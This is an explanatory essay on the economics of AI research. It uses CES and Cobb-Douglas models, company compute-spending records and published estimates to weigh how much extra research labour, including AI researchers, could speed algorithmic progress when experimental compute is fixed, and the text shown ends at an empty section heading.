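# Returns to research labour when experimental compute is fixed

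## What are research labour and experimental compute, and why hold one of them fixed?

AI research has two main inputs. Research labour is the thinking, coding, designing and interpreting done by people and, increasingly, by AI systems working alongside them. Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs and tests. Companies can expand both, but they can add AI labour faster, because starting more copies of an AI system takes far less time than building a data centre. Economists and forecasters therefore ask how much faster research would go if labour grew a great deal and experimental compute did not grow at all. The answer matters for predicting how quickly AI could improve once AI systems do most of the research.

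L stands for research labour and E for experimental compute. E excludes two other uses of computing power. Training compute goes into the final training run of a model that a company releases. Inference compute runs a model after its training, whether the model is answering customers or working as a researcher. An AI system that writes the code for an experiment therefore supplies labour, but it uses chips that could have run the experiment.

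### One idea, from proposal to final run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster from more mathematical text and less general web text. Before that idea is used in a released model, it goes through roughly these steps, with approximate waiting times.

| Step | Labour | Compute | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the new mixture; decide what result would count as success | None | None |
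| Coding | Build the dataset, change the training code, fix bugs | A little, for debugging | Minutes |
| Small test | Start the runs and check on them | A few chips train small models on the old and new mixtures | Hours to days |
| Larger test | Repeat the comparison on bigger models | Many chips | Days to weeks, plus any queue for chips |
| Analysis, after each test | Judge whether the gain is real and worth pursuing | Little | None |
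| Final training run | Combine the idea with other changes; watch for faults | Training compute, no longer part of E | Weeks to months |

Researchers run the larger test because a gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a big one. The version that takes the most compute is the near-frontier experiment, which is run at the scale of the largest current models or gives results that researchers can reliably extrapolate to that scale.

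Few developers publish records of this cycle. Kyutai, a privately funded open-science lab, shared its logs for Moshi, a speech model that it built over nine months. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs' 3,534 training runs, which cover everything except the model's text backbone. The team ran many short jobs on few chips early on, and later used most of the machines for a handful of long runs. Runs of less than one GPU-day (one graphics processor working for a day) made up 42% of the total but used very little of the compute, while 13% of the runs used 89% of it. Of all the runs, 1,472 failed, and nearly all of those were small.

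Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a clearer example of this waiting. According to the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the larger reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Nine of those days went to post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The team ran each of these stages several times because theory gave little guidance on the right settings. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one group of chips generates attempts at problems and another trains the model on them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the training group sat idle about 75% of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold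 a year since 2020.

### Efficiency, elasticity and substitution

An idea that survives the cycle raises algorithmic efficiency, or A. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same capability takes half the compute. By their figures, the training compute needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. An Epoch AI essay that counts better data and all stages of training gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Growth in A, the output side of the question, is therefore poorly measured.

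An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If spreading 10% more fertiliser on the same field produces 3% more grain, the elasticity is about 0.3. In AI research, the output is the rate at which A improves, and the relevant elasticity is that rate's response to L with E held constant. If that elasticity were, for example, 0.3 and stayed constant, doubling the labour would speed research up by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and ten times the labour would only double the speed.

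A haulage firm with ten lorries gains a lot from its tenth driver and next to nothing from its fiftieth, because drivers and lorries are complements. A household that can burn either gas or wood can stay warm with more of one and less of the other, so gas and wood are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, sigma, measures how readily one input replaces another. When sigma is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling. When sigma is above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no such ceiling. Much of the quantitative argument about AI research is over the value of sigma in the formula that standard models use to combine research labour (L) and experimental compute (E) into a single quantity, research effort.

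### Three ways to add labour

A company can increase its research labour by hiring more researchers to work in parallel, getting its existing researchers to work faster or longer, or employing better ones. These have quite different effects when experimental compute is fixed.

Extra researchers propose more experiments, which compete for the same chips. A lab with 10,000 chips has 100 per person if it employs 100 researchers but only ten if it employs 1,000, so experiments must be smaller or wait longer to run. Some of the added researchers will also duplicate one another's work or wait for it, a loss called the parallelisation penalty.

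Working faster shortens design, coding and analysis, but not the experimental runs. Suppose a test needs four days of human work and six days of computing. Researchers who work twice as fast finish it in eight days instead of ten, and infinitely fast researchers would still need six. Faster work can therefore increase the number of tests completed in a given time by at most two thirds, and only if chips are available whenever needed. If the chips already run day and night, faster researchers cannot complete more runs of the same size. To make faster progress, they have to make the runs smaller or more informative.

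Better researchers learn more from the same compute. They catch bugs before launching a job, design smaller tests that answer the same question, and drop bad ideas without testing them. In the Moshi logs, debugging and failed runs together took almost 14% of the compute, so a team that never made such mistakes would have freed about a seventh of its budget. Design and tuning took 71%, including work on directions that the team later abandoned. Savings there depend largely on judging which experiments are worth running, a skill many researchers call "research taste". We can't tell from the logs how much of that 71% a team with better judgement would have skipped.

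### How much compute goes to experiments

The best-known estimate concerns OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter amortised over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts research compute for 2024 at $2 billion. It added the training and research sums because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between the two. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion total.

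Both numbers are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even if all three figures were at the top of their ranges, the model would have cost about $1.2 billion, close to a quarter of the R&D total.

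Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended Epoch's exercise to MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They converted the estimated number of calculations used to train each published model into dollars, using assumed ranges for chip prices and utilization, and sampled from those ranges 50,000 times to measure the uncertainty in the result. Their central estimates put final runs at 22.6% of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Because experiments leave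 chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending.

Two newer studies use internal records. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding the generation of synthetic data, and found that 82.2% went to development, which covers trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings. The figure was about 50% for an earlier generation of models. They attribute the rise to the number of stages in modern training, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, the long first stage, and more than 91% in every post-training stage. In the Moshi project, the final runs took less than 4% of the total compute. Novelty seems to explain part of the gap. The final run of Moshi's fairly standard text backbone took 15.5% of that component's compute,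 while the main speech model, a new kind of system, needed around 40 times the compute of its final training. Denain and Wu looked for a similar pattern between companies, reasoning that followers can copy what leaders have already tested, and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

Kyutai and the Allen Institute both work at a smaller scale than the largest companies. The latest disclosure from one of those companies, Anthropic's IPO filing, does not separate compute spending on experiments from spending on final runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and internal use.

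These figures are also imperfect measures of E because compute outside the final runs includes synthetic data and, at the companies, unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues treat OpenAI's remaining 90% as experimental compute, but strictly it is an upper bound. A growing part of it may now go to research labour. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but add that there is almost no data on how large that share is.

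### Why forecasters hold compute fixed

Compute is not fixed in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, with about half of the 2025 total going to R&D. One reason to hold compute fixed anyway is that an elasticity measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay constant. If research labour (L) and experimental compute (E) both triple and research speeds up, we can't tell how much of the speedup came from each.

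The more substantive reason for holding compute fixed is timing. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a company with enough computing power to train a leading model can then use it to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. Once such copies could do everything a human researcher does, the research workforce could soon grow by orders of magnitude. The paper adds that if the first such systems need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million of them would amount to only a few thousand experts, at least until running them took less computing power.

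Chips and power stations grow much more slowly. Anthropic's filing describes capacity that the company bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the whole build-out would take dramatic economic changes. Even if compute grew fourfold a year, it would grow only about 1.4-fold in a quarter, while the workforce might grow a hundredfold. Treating compute as constant is therefore a tolerable approximation over a quarter, but a bad one over several years. Forethought expects hardware to keep growing, but holds it constant to isolate one scenario, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software very fast on a fixed stock of machines. Fixing all hardware is a stricter condition than fixing E, because each additional AI researcher then uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

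Researchers disagree about what such a boom in labour would achieve. Those who expect little from it think that progress comes mainly from large experiments, that small ones are a poor guide to what works at scale, and that the big companies' chips are already in constant use, so additional researchers would mostly wait for compute. Those who expect a lot reply that additional researchers would design tests that need less compute, waste fewer runs and choose ideas more carefully, instead of running the same experiments. Each gain in A would also reduce the compute needed for the next round. In the terms above, the first group thinks that L and E are strong complements, and the second thinks either that they are not or that the ceiling is far above today's pace of research.

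## How much progress does extra labour buy in the standard models?

The standard models combine research labour (L) and experimental compute (E) into research effort (F), which determines how fast algorithmic efficiency (A) improves. Their formulas differ mainly in how far labour can make up for fixed compute. In the examples below, L = 1 and E = 1 represent a lab's labour and compute today, so F also starts at 1, and L = 10 means ten times today's labour.

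### Perfect complements and Cobb-Douglas

Suppose every experiment takes a week of one researcher's time and 1,000 GPU-hours, and a lab has 100 researchers and 100,000 GPU-hours a week. The lab completes 100 experiments a week, and would still complete 100 if it hired 900 more people. In this case labour and compute are perfect complements, sigma is 0, and F is the smaller of L and E. Extra labour helps only while the lab has too few researchers to use all its compute.

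Real researchers have more room than that, because they can shrink an experiment or replace it with a better one. The Cobb-Douglas function allows for this:

F = E^a × L^(1 − a)

The weight a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute, and 1 − a is the elasticity with respect to labour. Sigma is exactly 1. With E fixed, 1% more labour raises effort by (1 − a)%, however much labour the lab already has. If 1 − a is 1/3, ten times the labour gives 2.15 times the effort, 100 times gives 4.6 and 1,000 times gives 10. Effort has no ceiling as labour grows, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before. With the same exponent of 1/3, one more researcher adds about a fifth as much at ten times today's labour as at today's level, and about a twentieth as much at 100 times.

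Nobody knows labour's exponent precisely. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes 1/2. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, puts compute's exponent at about 2/3, according to the forum's automated summary, which leaves 1/3 for labour. Forethought also cites interviews for AI 2027, a scenario forecast, in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that guess implies an exponent of 0.22 for compute and 0.78 for labour. With 100 times the labour, an exponent of 1/3 gives 4.6 times the research effort, while an exponent of 0.78 gives about 36 times.

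### The CES formula and its ceiling

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, lets sigma take other values:

F = [a × E^rho + (1 − a) × L^rho]^(1/rho), where sigma = 1/(1 − rho)

The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas as rho approaches 0, and perfect complements as rho falls towards minus infinity. A rho between 0 and 1 makes labour and compute substitutes. Most of the dispute is about negative values, which make them complements, more strongly the lower rho is.

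This example uses equal weights and a rho of −0.2, which corresponds to a sigma of about 0.83. The labour term, L^(−0.2), falls from 1 today to 0.63 at ten times the labour and 0.25 at 1,000 times, while the compute term stays at 1. At ten times the labour, the average of the two terms is about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/rho, which is −5, gives an effort of 2.8. Effort is 6.0 at 100 times the labour and 10.4 at 1,000 times.

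As L grows, the labour term approaches zero, leaving only a × E^rho in the bracket, so effort approaches a^(1/rho) × E. With these numbers, that limit is 0.5^(−5) × E, or 32 × E. Doubling the chips would double E and therefore the limit, but adding labour would not change it.

The marginal return to labour falls faster than under Cobb-Douglas because the elasticity with respect to labour also falls as labour grows. With E fixed, this elasticity equals labour's term, (1 − a) × L^rho, divided by the whole bracket. In the example, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.39 at ten times the labour, 0.28 at 100 times and 0.20 at 1,000 times.

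The table gives research effort as a multiple of today's, with E fixed.

| Formula | Sigma | Labour's weight | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements, no shortage of labour | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, rho = −0.5 | 0.67 | 1/2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| CES, rho = −0.2 | 0.83 | 1/2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| CES, rho = −0.1 | 0.91 | 1/2 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
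| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1/2 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | None |
| CES, rho = −0.2 | 0.83 | 1/3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1/3 | 2.15 | 4.6 | 10 | None |

A small change in rho, from −0.5 to −0.1, raises the ceiling from 4 to 1,024, but it makes little difference for a modest increase in labour. At ten times today's labour, every equal-weight row except perfect complements gives a value between 2.3 and 3.2.

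The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights, which get much less attention than rho. With rho at −0.2, the ceiling is 7.6 if labour's weight is 1/3, 32 if it is 1/2 and 243 if it is 2/3. A Cobb-Douglas function with a small labour exponent can at first give less progress than a CES function with a ceiling. The bottom row of the table stays below the row with a ceiling of 32 until labour has grown more than a thousandfold.

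### The parallelisation penalty

Effort still has to turn into progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model the productivity of whole economies:

growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × F^lambda

Theta is a constant that sets the scale. Beta measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. It matters for growth over time, where acceleration depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call the product of elasticities around each feedback loop. At today's level of A, only lambda affects how much faster research goes. A lambda below 1 represents the parallelisation penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes".

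This penalty applies even when compute grows as fast as labour. If lambda is 0.6, the value Forethought uses, a lab that increases both its labour and its compute tenfold raises effort tenfold but speeds up progress only fourfold, because 10^0.6 is about 4. Fixed compute adds a second loss. In the CES example with equal weights and rho at −0.2, ten times the labour speeds up progress 1.8-fold, compared with 2.8-fold without the penalty, and the ceiling on the speed-up drops from 32-fold to 8-fold.

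That drop depends on where the penalty goes in the formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to all research effort, as in the equation above. If it applied only to labour, before labour combined with compute, the ceiling would stay at 32 and the lab would approach it more slowly, reaching 5.2 instead of 10.4 at 1,000 times the labour. Penalising all research effort makes more sense when two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, which wastes compute as well as labour, than when two people write the same code, which wastes only labour.

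Progress also depends on whether the extra labour comes as more researchers or faster ones. Forethought imagines a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and uses a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of 1/2. The penalty applies to the thirtyfold increase in numbers, which therefore speeds progress up by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. It doesn't apply to the thirtyfold increase in thinking speed, which contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. If the penalty applied to the whole 900-fold increase in labour, progress would be 7.7 times as fast.

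Exempting speed is generous when compute is fixed, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the experimental runs. The 5.5 therefore assumes that researchers use all their extra thinking time productively between runs. Forethought treats the calculation as one rough approach among several, including surveys of researchers, and settles on a median speedup of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

Evidence on lambda is thin. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of R&D studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs. They also report that in many practical cases no measure of inputs fits the data significantly better than a lambda of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect. That is implausible, so the data must often be too poor to identify the parameter. Researchers who count only people may also miss the growth of experimental compute. If labour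 and compute grew together, they would attribute the effect of compute to labour.

### The bottleneck argument

Early estimates of whether AI could speed up its own development mostly left compute out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats research effort as just the amount of thinking that a fixed stock of chips can produce, so better software provides more researchers, who then improve the software further. The post warns that if experiments also matter, and their compute needs don't fall much as software improves, the model overstates the case for runaway progress.

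Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* builds an argument on that warning. If labour were the only input, a software explosion would be about as likely as not. But AI research also needs data from experiments, and if the two inputs are complements, AI systems could speed up progress only until they ran short of compute and had to wait for more chips to be built and installed. How soon they would run short depends on sigma. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used 0.7, from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, it argued, an explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

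Epoch AI offered two supporting observations. Among the fields of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Decades of automation in programming and laboratory work had also not led to explosive growth in research. The first pattern could be a coincidence, or heavy spending on AI could have driven both compute and progress. Epoch AI accepts that the pattern can't show how complementary the inputs are. The second observation concerns how well research tasks substitute for one another, not whether thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI called the evidence low in quality and did not rule out a sigma of 1 or more.

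Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he labels a rough research note, informally restates the sceptic's argument in order to answer it. The sceptic says machine learning is empirical and experiments need chips. An optimist replies that researchers could make their experiments as efficient as possible and then keep up that faster pace. The sceptic answers that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments, and with compute fixed the pace must eventually fall.

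Davidson's formal version is the CES formula with equal weights. He rounds the manufacturing figure to a rho of −0.4, which gives a maximum speed about six times today's. A sigma of exactly 0.7 gives five times. The wider range of economic estimates he had heard of, from −1.2 to −0.15, puts the maximum between roughly 2 and 100 times today's speed. These are limits on the speed of progress, whereas Epoch AI's claim was about how far software would improve before progress slowed. Davidson couldn't work out how Epoch AI had got from a speed limit to that claim. A sixfold speedup that lasted for years would still produce a lot of progress, and whether it would last depends on beta.

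### Davidson's replies about the value of rho

In three of his seven replies, Davidson accepts the CES formula, at least for the sake of argument, but disputes the number economists put into it.

His mildest reply is that estimates of rho are messy, with poor data and many confounding factors. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. It justifies a wider range around −0.4, including values below it, but gives no reason to move the middle of the range towards zero.

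He also points out that studies covering longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of extra workers straight away but later find production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Over the long run, Cobb-Douglas describes economic growth well. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks, so rho would soon look close to 0.

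This is a better argument, because it gives a mechanism that raises rho. But it draws on a history in which machinery mostly accumulated faster than workers, and the AI case is the reverse. A lab also has to find out whether its new methods work, which may itself take experiments. Davidson adds a toy example in which unlimited AI researchers replace experiments altogether by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He concedes that this isn't practical. It also wouldn't save any chips, because the AI researchers run on chips themselves and would use them far less efficiently than if the chips did the arithmetic directly.

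The reply that most influences his own estimate starts from the maximum possible speed-up and infers rho from it. He finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally capable researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, which rules out a rho below about −0.3. He also doubts that the maximum is below thirtyfold, which would rule out a rho below −0.2. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what abundant labour could do. Researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimise every piece of software a lab uses. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of a smaller experiment, so he expects manufacturing estimates to exaggerate the bottleneck.

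The factory comparison is a good reason to distrust the borrowed number. The rest of the argument amounts to choosing rho to fit an intuition about the answer, so the formula isn't independent evidence for that answer. The choice of rho also depends on giving labour and compute equal weights. If labour's weight is 1/3, a maximum speed of at least 30 requires a rho above about −0.12, not −0.2. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

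### Davidson's replies about the formula

His other four replies question whether CES is the right formula, or whether its inputs are the right ones.

Economists usually estimate rho from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while forecasts of automated research depend on it holding over factors of thousands or millions. By the table's formulas with equal weights, doubling labour raises effort by 37% if rho is −0.5, by 40% if it is −0.2, and by 41% if it is −0.1 or 0. These increases are nearly the same, but the corresponding ceilings on effort are 4, 32 and 1,024 times its starting level, with no ceiling when rho is 0. A function other than CES could also match these increases over that range and have a different ceiling. This objection weakens confident pessimism and confident optimism equally, because the true curve could flatten either earlier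 or later than CES predicts.

The estimates also come from adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every employee were as good as the company's best instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six, which already exceeds the ceiling of five implied by the manufacturing estimate. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, but if they are right, either the estimate or the formula is wrong for AI research.

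The survey doesn't settle how ability should enter the formula. If a brilliant researcher counts as many ordinary ones, greater ability only increases L, and the ceiling doesn't change. Ability raises the ceiling only if it lets researchers learn more from each experiment, for example by running the right test or noticing in an hour that a week-long run is pointless. In the formula, this has the same effect as multiplying E.

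Davidson also argues that the input researchers need is experiments, which can grow even if compute is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu write that number as E divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Better algorithms leave the ratio unchanged because they make small runs and frontier runs more efficient in the same proportion.

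Davidson replies that researchers may manage with ever smaller experiments, and that algorithms kept improving over the past decade while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Checking that historical claim would require company records. Both points concern what happens after software has improved. When labour first jumps and A has not yet changed, the lab can run no more experiments than before, so the immediate speedup is the one in the table.

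His last reply, which he ranks as the most important, is that CES treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. AI could instead improve by several routes, some of which need few large experiments: extrapolating from small experiments, writing better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan), or using a model's output to produce better training data. A lab with abundant labour would concentrate on whichever route made best use of it, so the bottleneck argument works only if compute limits every route.

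This is mathematically sound, because if total progress is the sum of several routes and one of them has no ceiling, the total has no ceiling either. But that route may start small. Suppose it supplies 5% of today's progress and follows Cobb-Douglas with a labour exponent of 1/2. A thousand times the labour would make it about 32 times as productive, which adds only 1.6 times today's total pace. Researchers would also have to keep finding ideas on this route, and the results would have to hold up in large models, which the lab can check only by using compute.

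Davidson thinks rho most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He says that predictions within this range don't differ much until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the difference, because with equal weights the predictions for −0.2 and 0 already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute (the training compute multiplied by A) at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite compute bottlenecks. His case against using the manufacturing estimate of rho is strong, but his own range rests mainly on judgements about what very capable researchers could do, which nobody has been able to observe.

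### What a single quantity of labour leaves out

Whitfill and Wu list uniform labour among their simplifying assumptions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that if labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to replacing one excellent AI researcher with a very large number of mediocre ones.

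He therefore divides research into many tasks, some that AI systems can do and some that only people can do. The tasks are complements, with a sigma of 0.61 taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. This sigma describes how well one research task replaces another, not how well labour replaces experimental compute. As AI systems take over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, which then limit total research output. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − sigma)) times what the people could produce alone. This limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, 35 times at three quarters and 370 times at nine tenths.

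More copies of today's AI systems bring a lab closer to the current limit, while systems that can do new tasks raise that limit. A formula with a single labour term, L, can't represent this difference. Tadepalli's version only partly solves the problem. Within each task, it still treats many poor attempts as a substitute for one good one, which is easier to accept for fixing a bug than for inventing a new kind of model.

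The CES formula also keeps its weights fixed while labour grows a thousandfold. A lab with almost free labour would probably do different work. It could check every line of code before a run, analyse old results that nobody had time to look at, and try to use theory to answer questions it now answers by experiment. If such changes reduced compute's weight from 1/2 to 1/3, the ceiling at a rho of −0.2 would rise from 32 to 243. Tadepalli models a changing division of work between people and AI, but he explicitly leaves out limits on experimental compute. Large training runs aren't a task that AI systems can take over from people, so adding them to his model would impose a separate ceiling, which would rise only if researchers learned to manage with fewer or smaller runs.

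## What do AI companies' spending and hiring records show?

The values of sigma so far came from factories or from judgement about what researchers could do. AI companies' records are a more direct source. Each year these companies decide how much to spend on researchers and how much on chips, and between 2014 and 2024 computing became far cheaper relative to pay. If labour and compute were easy to swap, the companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. Whitfill and Wu used the companies' response to estimate sigma for frontier AI research. They got 2.58 when they measured compute as raw computing power, and −0.10 when they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments.

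### The two regressions

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of labour and experimental compute that gives it the research effort it wants. Let w be the yearly cost of an employee and r the price of a unit of computing. Under the CES formula, the cheapest mix satisfies

ln(E/L) = constant + sigma × ln(w/r)

Sigma is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when the cost of employees relative to compute rises by 1%. Suppose the price of compute halves and pay stays the same. With a sigma of 0.5, a company buys 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute falls relative to its spending on wages. With a sigma of 2, it buys four times as much, and its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. With a sigma of 1, the split of spending between compute and wages doesn't change.

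The data run through 2024 and cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu count 27 company-years, although the dates they list give 25. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time, not from lasting differences between them.

With raw compute as the input, sigma is estimated at 2.58. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation that also allows for errors in the data.

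Raw compute may be the wrong input, though. A test that taught researchers something useful about GPT-2 may teach them little about a model thousands of times larger, so they may need bigger tests as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore define the number of near-frontier experiments, N, as

N = x × E/T

where T is training compute and x is the gain from extrapolation. If E equals T, a lab can run one experiment at full scale. If its researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and the lab can run 1,000 experiments. Each one costs r × T/x, so experiments get dearer whenever frontier runs grow faster than chips get cheaper. With N in place of E in the CES formula, the cheapest mix satisfies

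ln(E/L) = constant + sigma × ln(w/r) + (1 − sigma) × ln T

As long as x doesn't change over time, it only shifts the constant, so nobody needs to know its value to estimate sigma.

The estimate from this version is −0.10. A negative sigma makes no sense in the model, but the standard errors, 0.18 and 0.42 in the simulation, are large enough that the true value could be zero, which would make labour and near-frontier experiments perfect complements. With the larger error, the 95% interval also reaches about 0.7, the manufacturing value that Epoch AI borrowed. So the result is consistent both with a lab gaining nothing from extra labour and with extra labour eventually raising its research effort to about five times today's level.

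### Why the same records give opposite answers

In a hypothetical example, the price of compute relative to wages falls to a quarter of its original level over a few years, and a company ends up with 16 times as much compute per employee. Its compute bill has quadrupled relative to its wage bill even though compute got cheaper, which can only happen if sigma is above 1. Here sigma is 2, because 4² = 16.

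Now suppose that frontier training runs also grew 16-fold. Each near-frontier experiment then costs four times as much relative to pay, but the company still runs exactly as many per employee as before, so sigma is 0.

Under both interpretations, compute takes a growing share of the budget. They differ on whether useful experiments became cheaper or more expensive, which depends on whether those experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. Spending records can't settle this, because a lab that needs larger experiments would have the same accounts as one that simply likes having more compute.

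Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. They have better data for raw compute, but if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of sigma, and doing so changes the estimate completely. However, they couldn't measure experimental compute separately from training compute, so this isn't a good test.

### One third of training compute

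No public record lists experimental compute by company and year. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up each company's models for the year, and carried the previous year's figure forward when a company released nothing major. They set experimental compute at one third of that total for every company and year, because The Information, a technology news site, had reported a 1 to 3 ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI in 2024.

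This has an odd consequence for the near-frontier version. If E is always T/3, then

ln(E/L) = ln T − ln L − ln 3

and ln T appears on both sides of the regression. Removing it from the left would change the coefficient on ln T and nothing else. Whitfill and Wu would have got exactly the same −0.10 by regressing headcount, with its sign reversed, on relative prices and training compute. What they found is that, for a given amount of training compute, companies didn't employ fewer people when people were relatively expensive. That is a fact about hiring, and it contains no separate information about experiments.

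It also weakens the test that seemed to count against raw compute. Training compute varies from year to year with release dates, and that noise now enters both sides of the equation, pushing the coefficient on ln T towards 1, the value the model predicts when sigma is zero. The underlying problem, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote, is that they in effect assume the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so this estimate could be badly wrong.

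The ratio looks far too low. Denain and Wu's shares for final training runs imply that all other R&D used about 9.4 times as much compute as the final runs at OpenAI, 7.1 times as much at Z.ai and 3.4 times as much at MiniMax. The mismatch probably comes from two different meanings of "training". OpenAI's training budget for 2024 was about six times what Epoch AI thinks the final runs of its released models cost, so it must have covered a lot of other work, but Whitfill and Wu applied the accounting ratio to a database that counts only the training of published models.

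An error in the ratio matters only if its size changes over time, because the constant absorbs any error that is the same every year. There is evidence that the ratio has changed. At the Allen Institute for AI, development rose from about half of all compute to 82% between generations of models, so the ratio of development to final-run compute rose from about 1 to 4.6. OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Davidson, however, guesses that over the past decade as a whole, frontier runs grew a little faster than the compute available for experiments, which would have lowered the ratio.

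The raw-compute estimate is less sensitive to such drift. For example, if the relative price of compute fell tenfold over the period, the ratio of E to T would have to have fallen about 38-fold for the true sigma to be 1 rather than the estimated 2.58, and nobody has suggested a change that large.

### How stable are the estimates?

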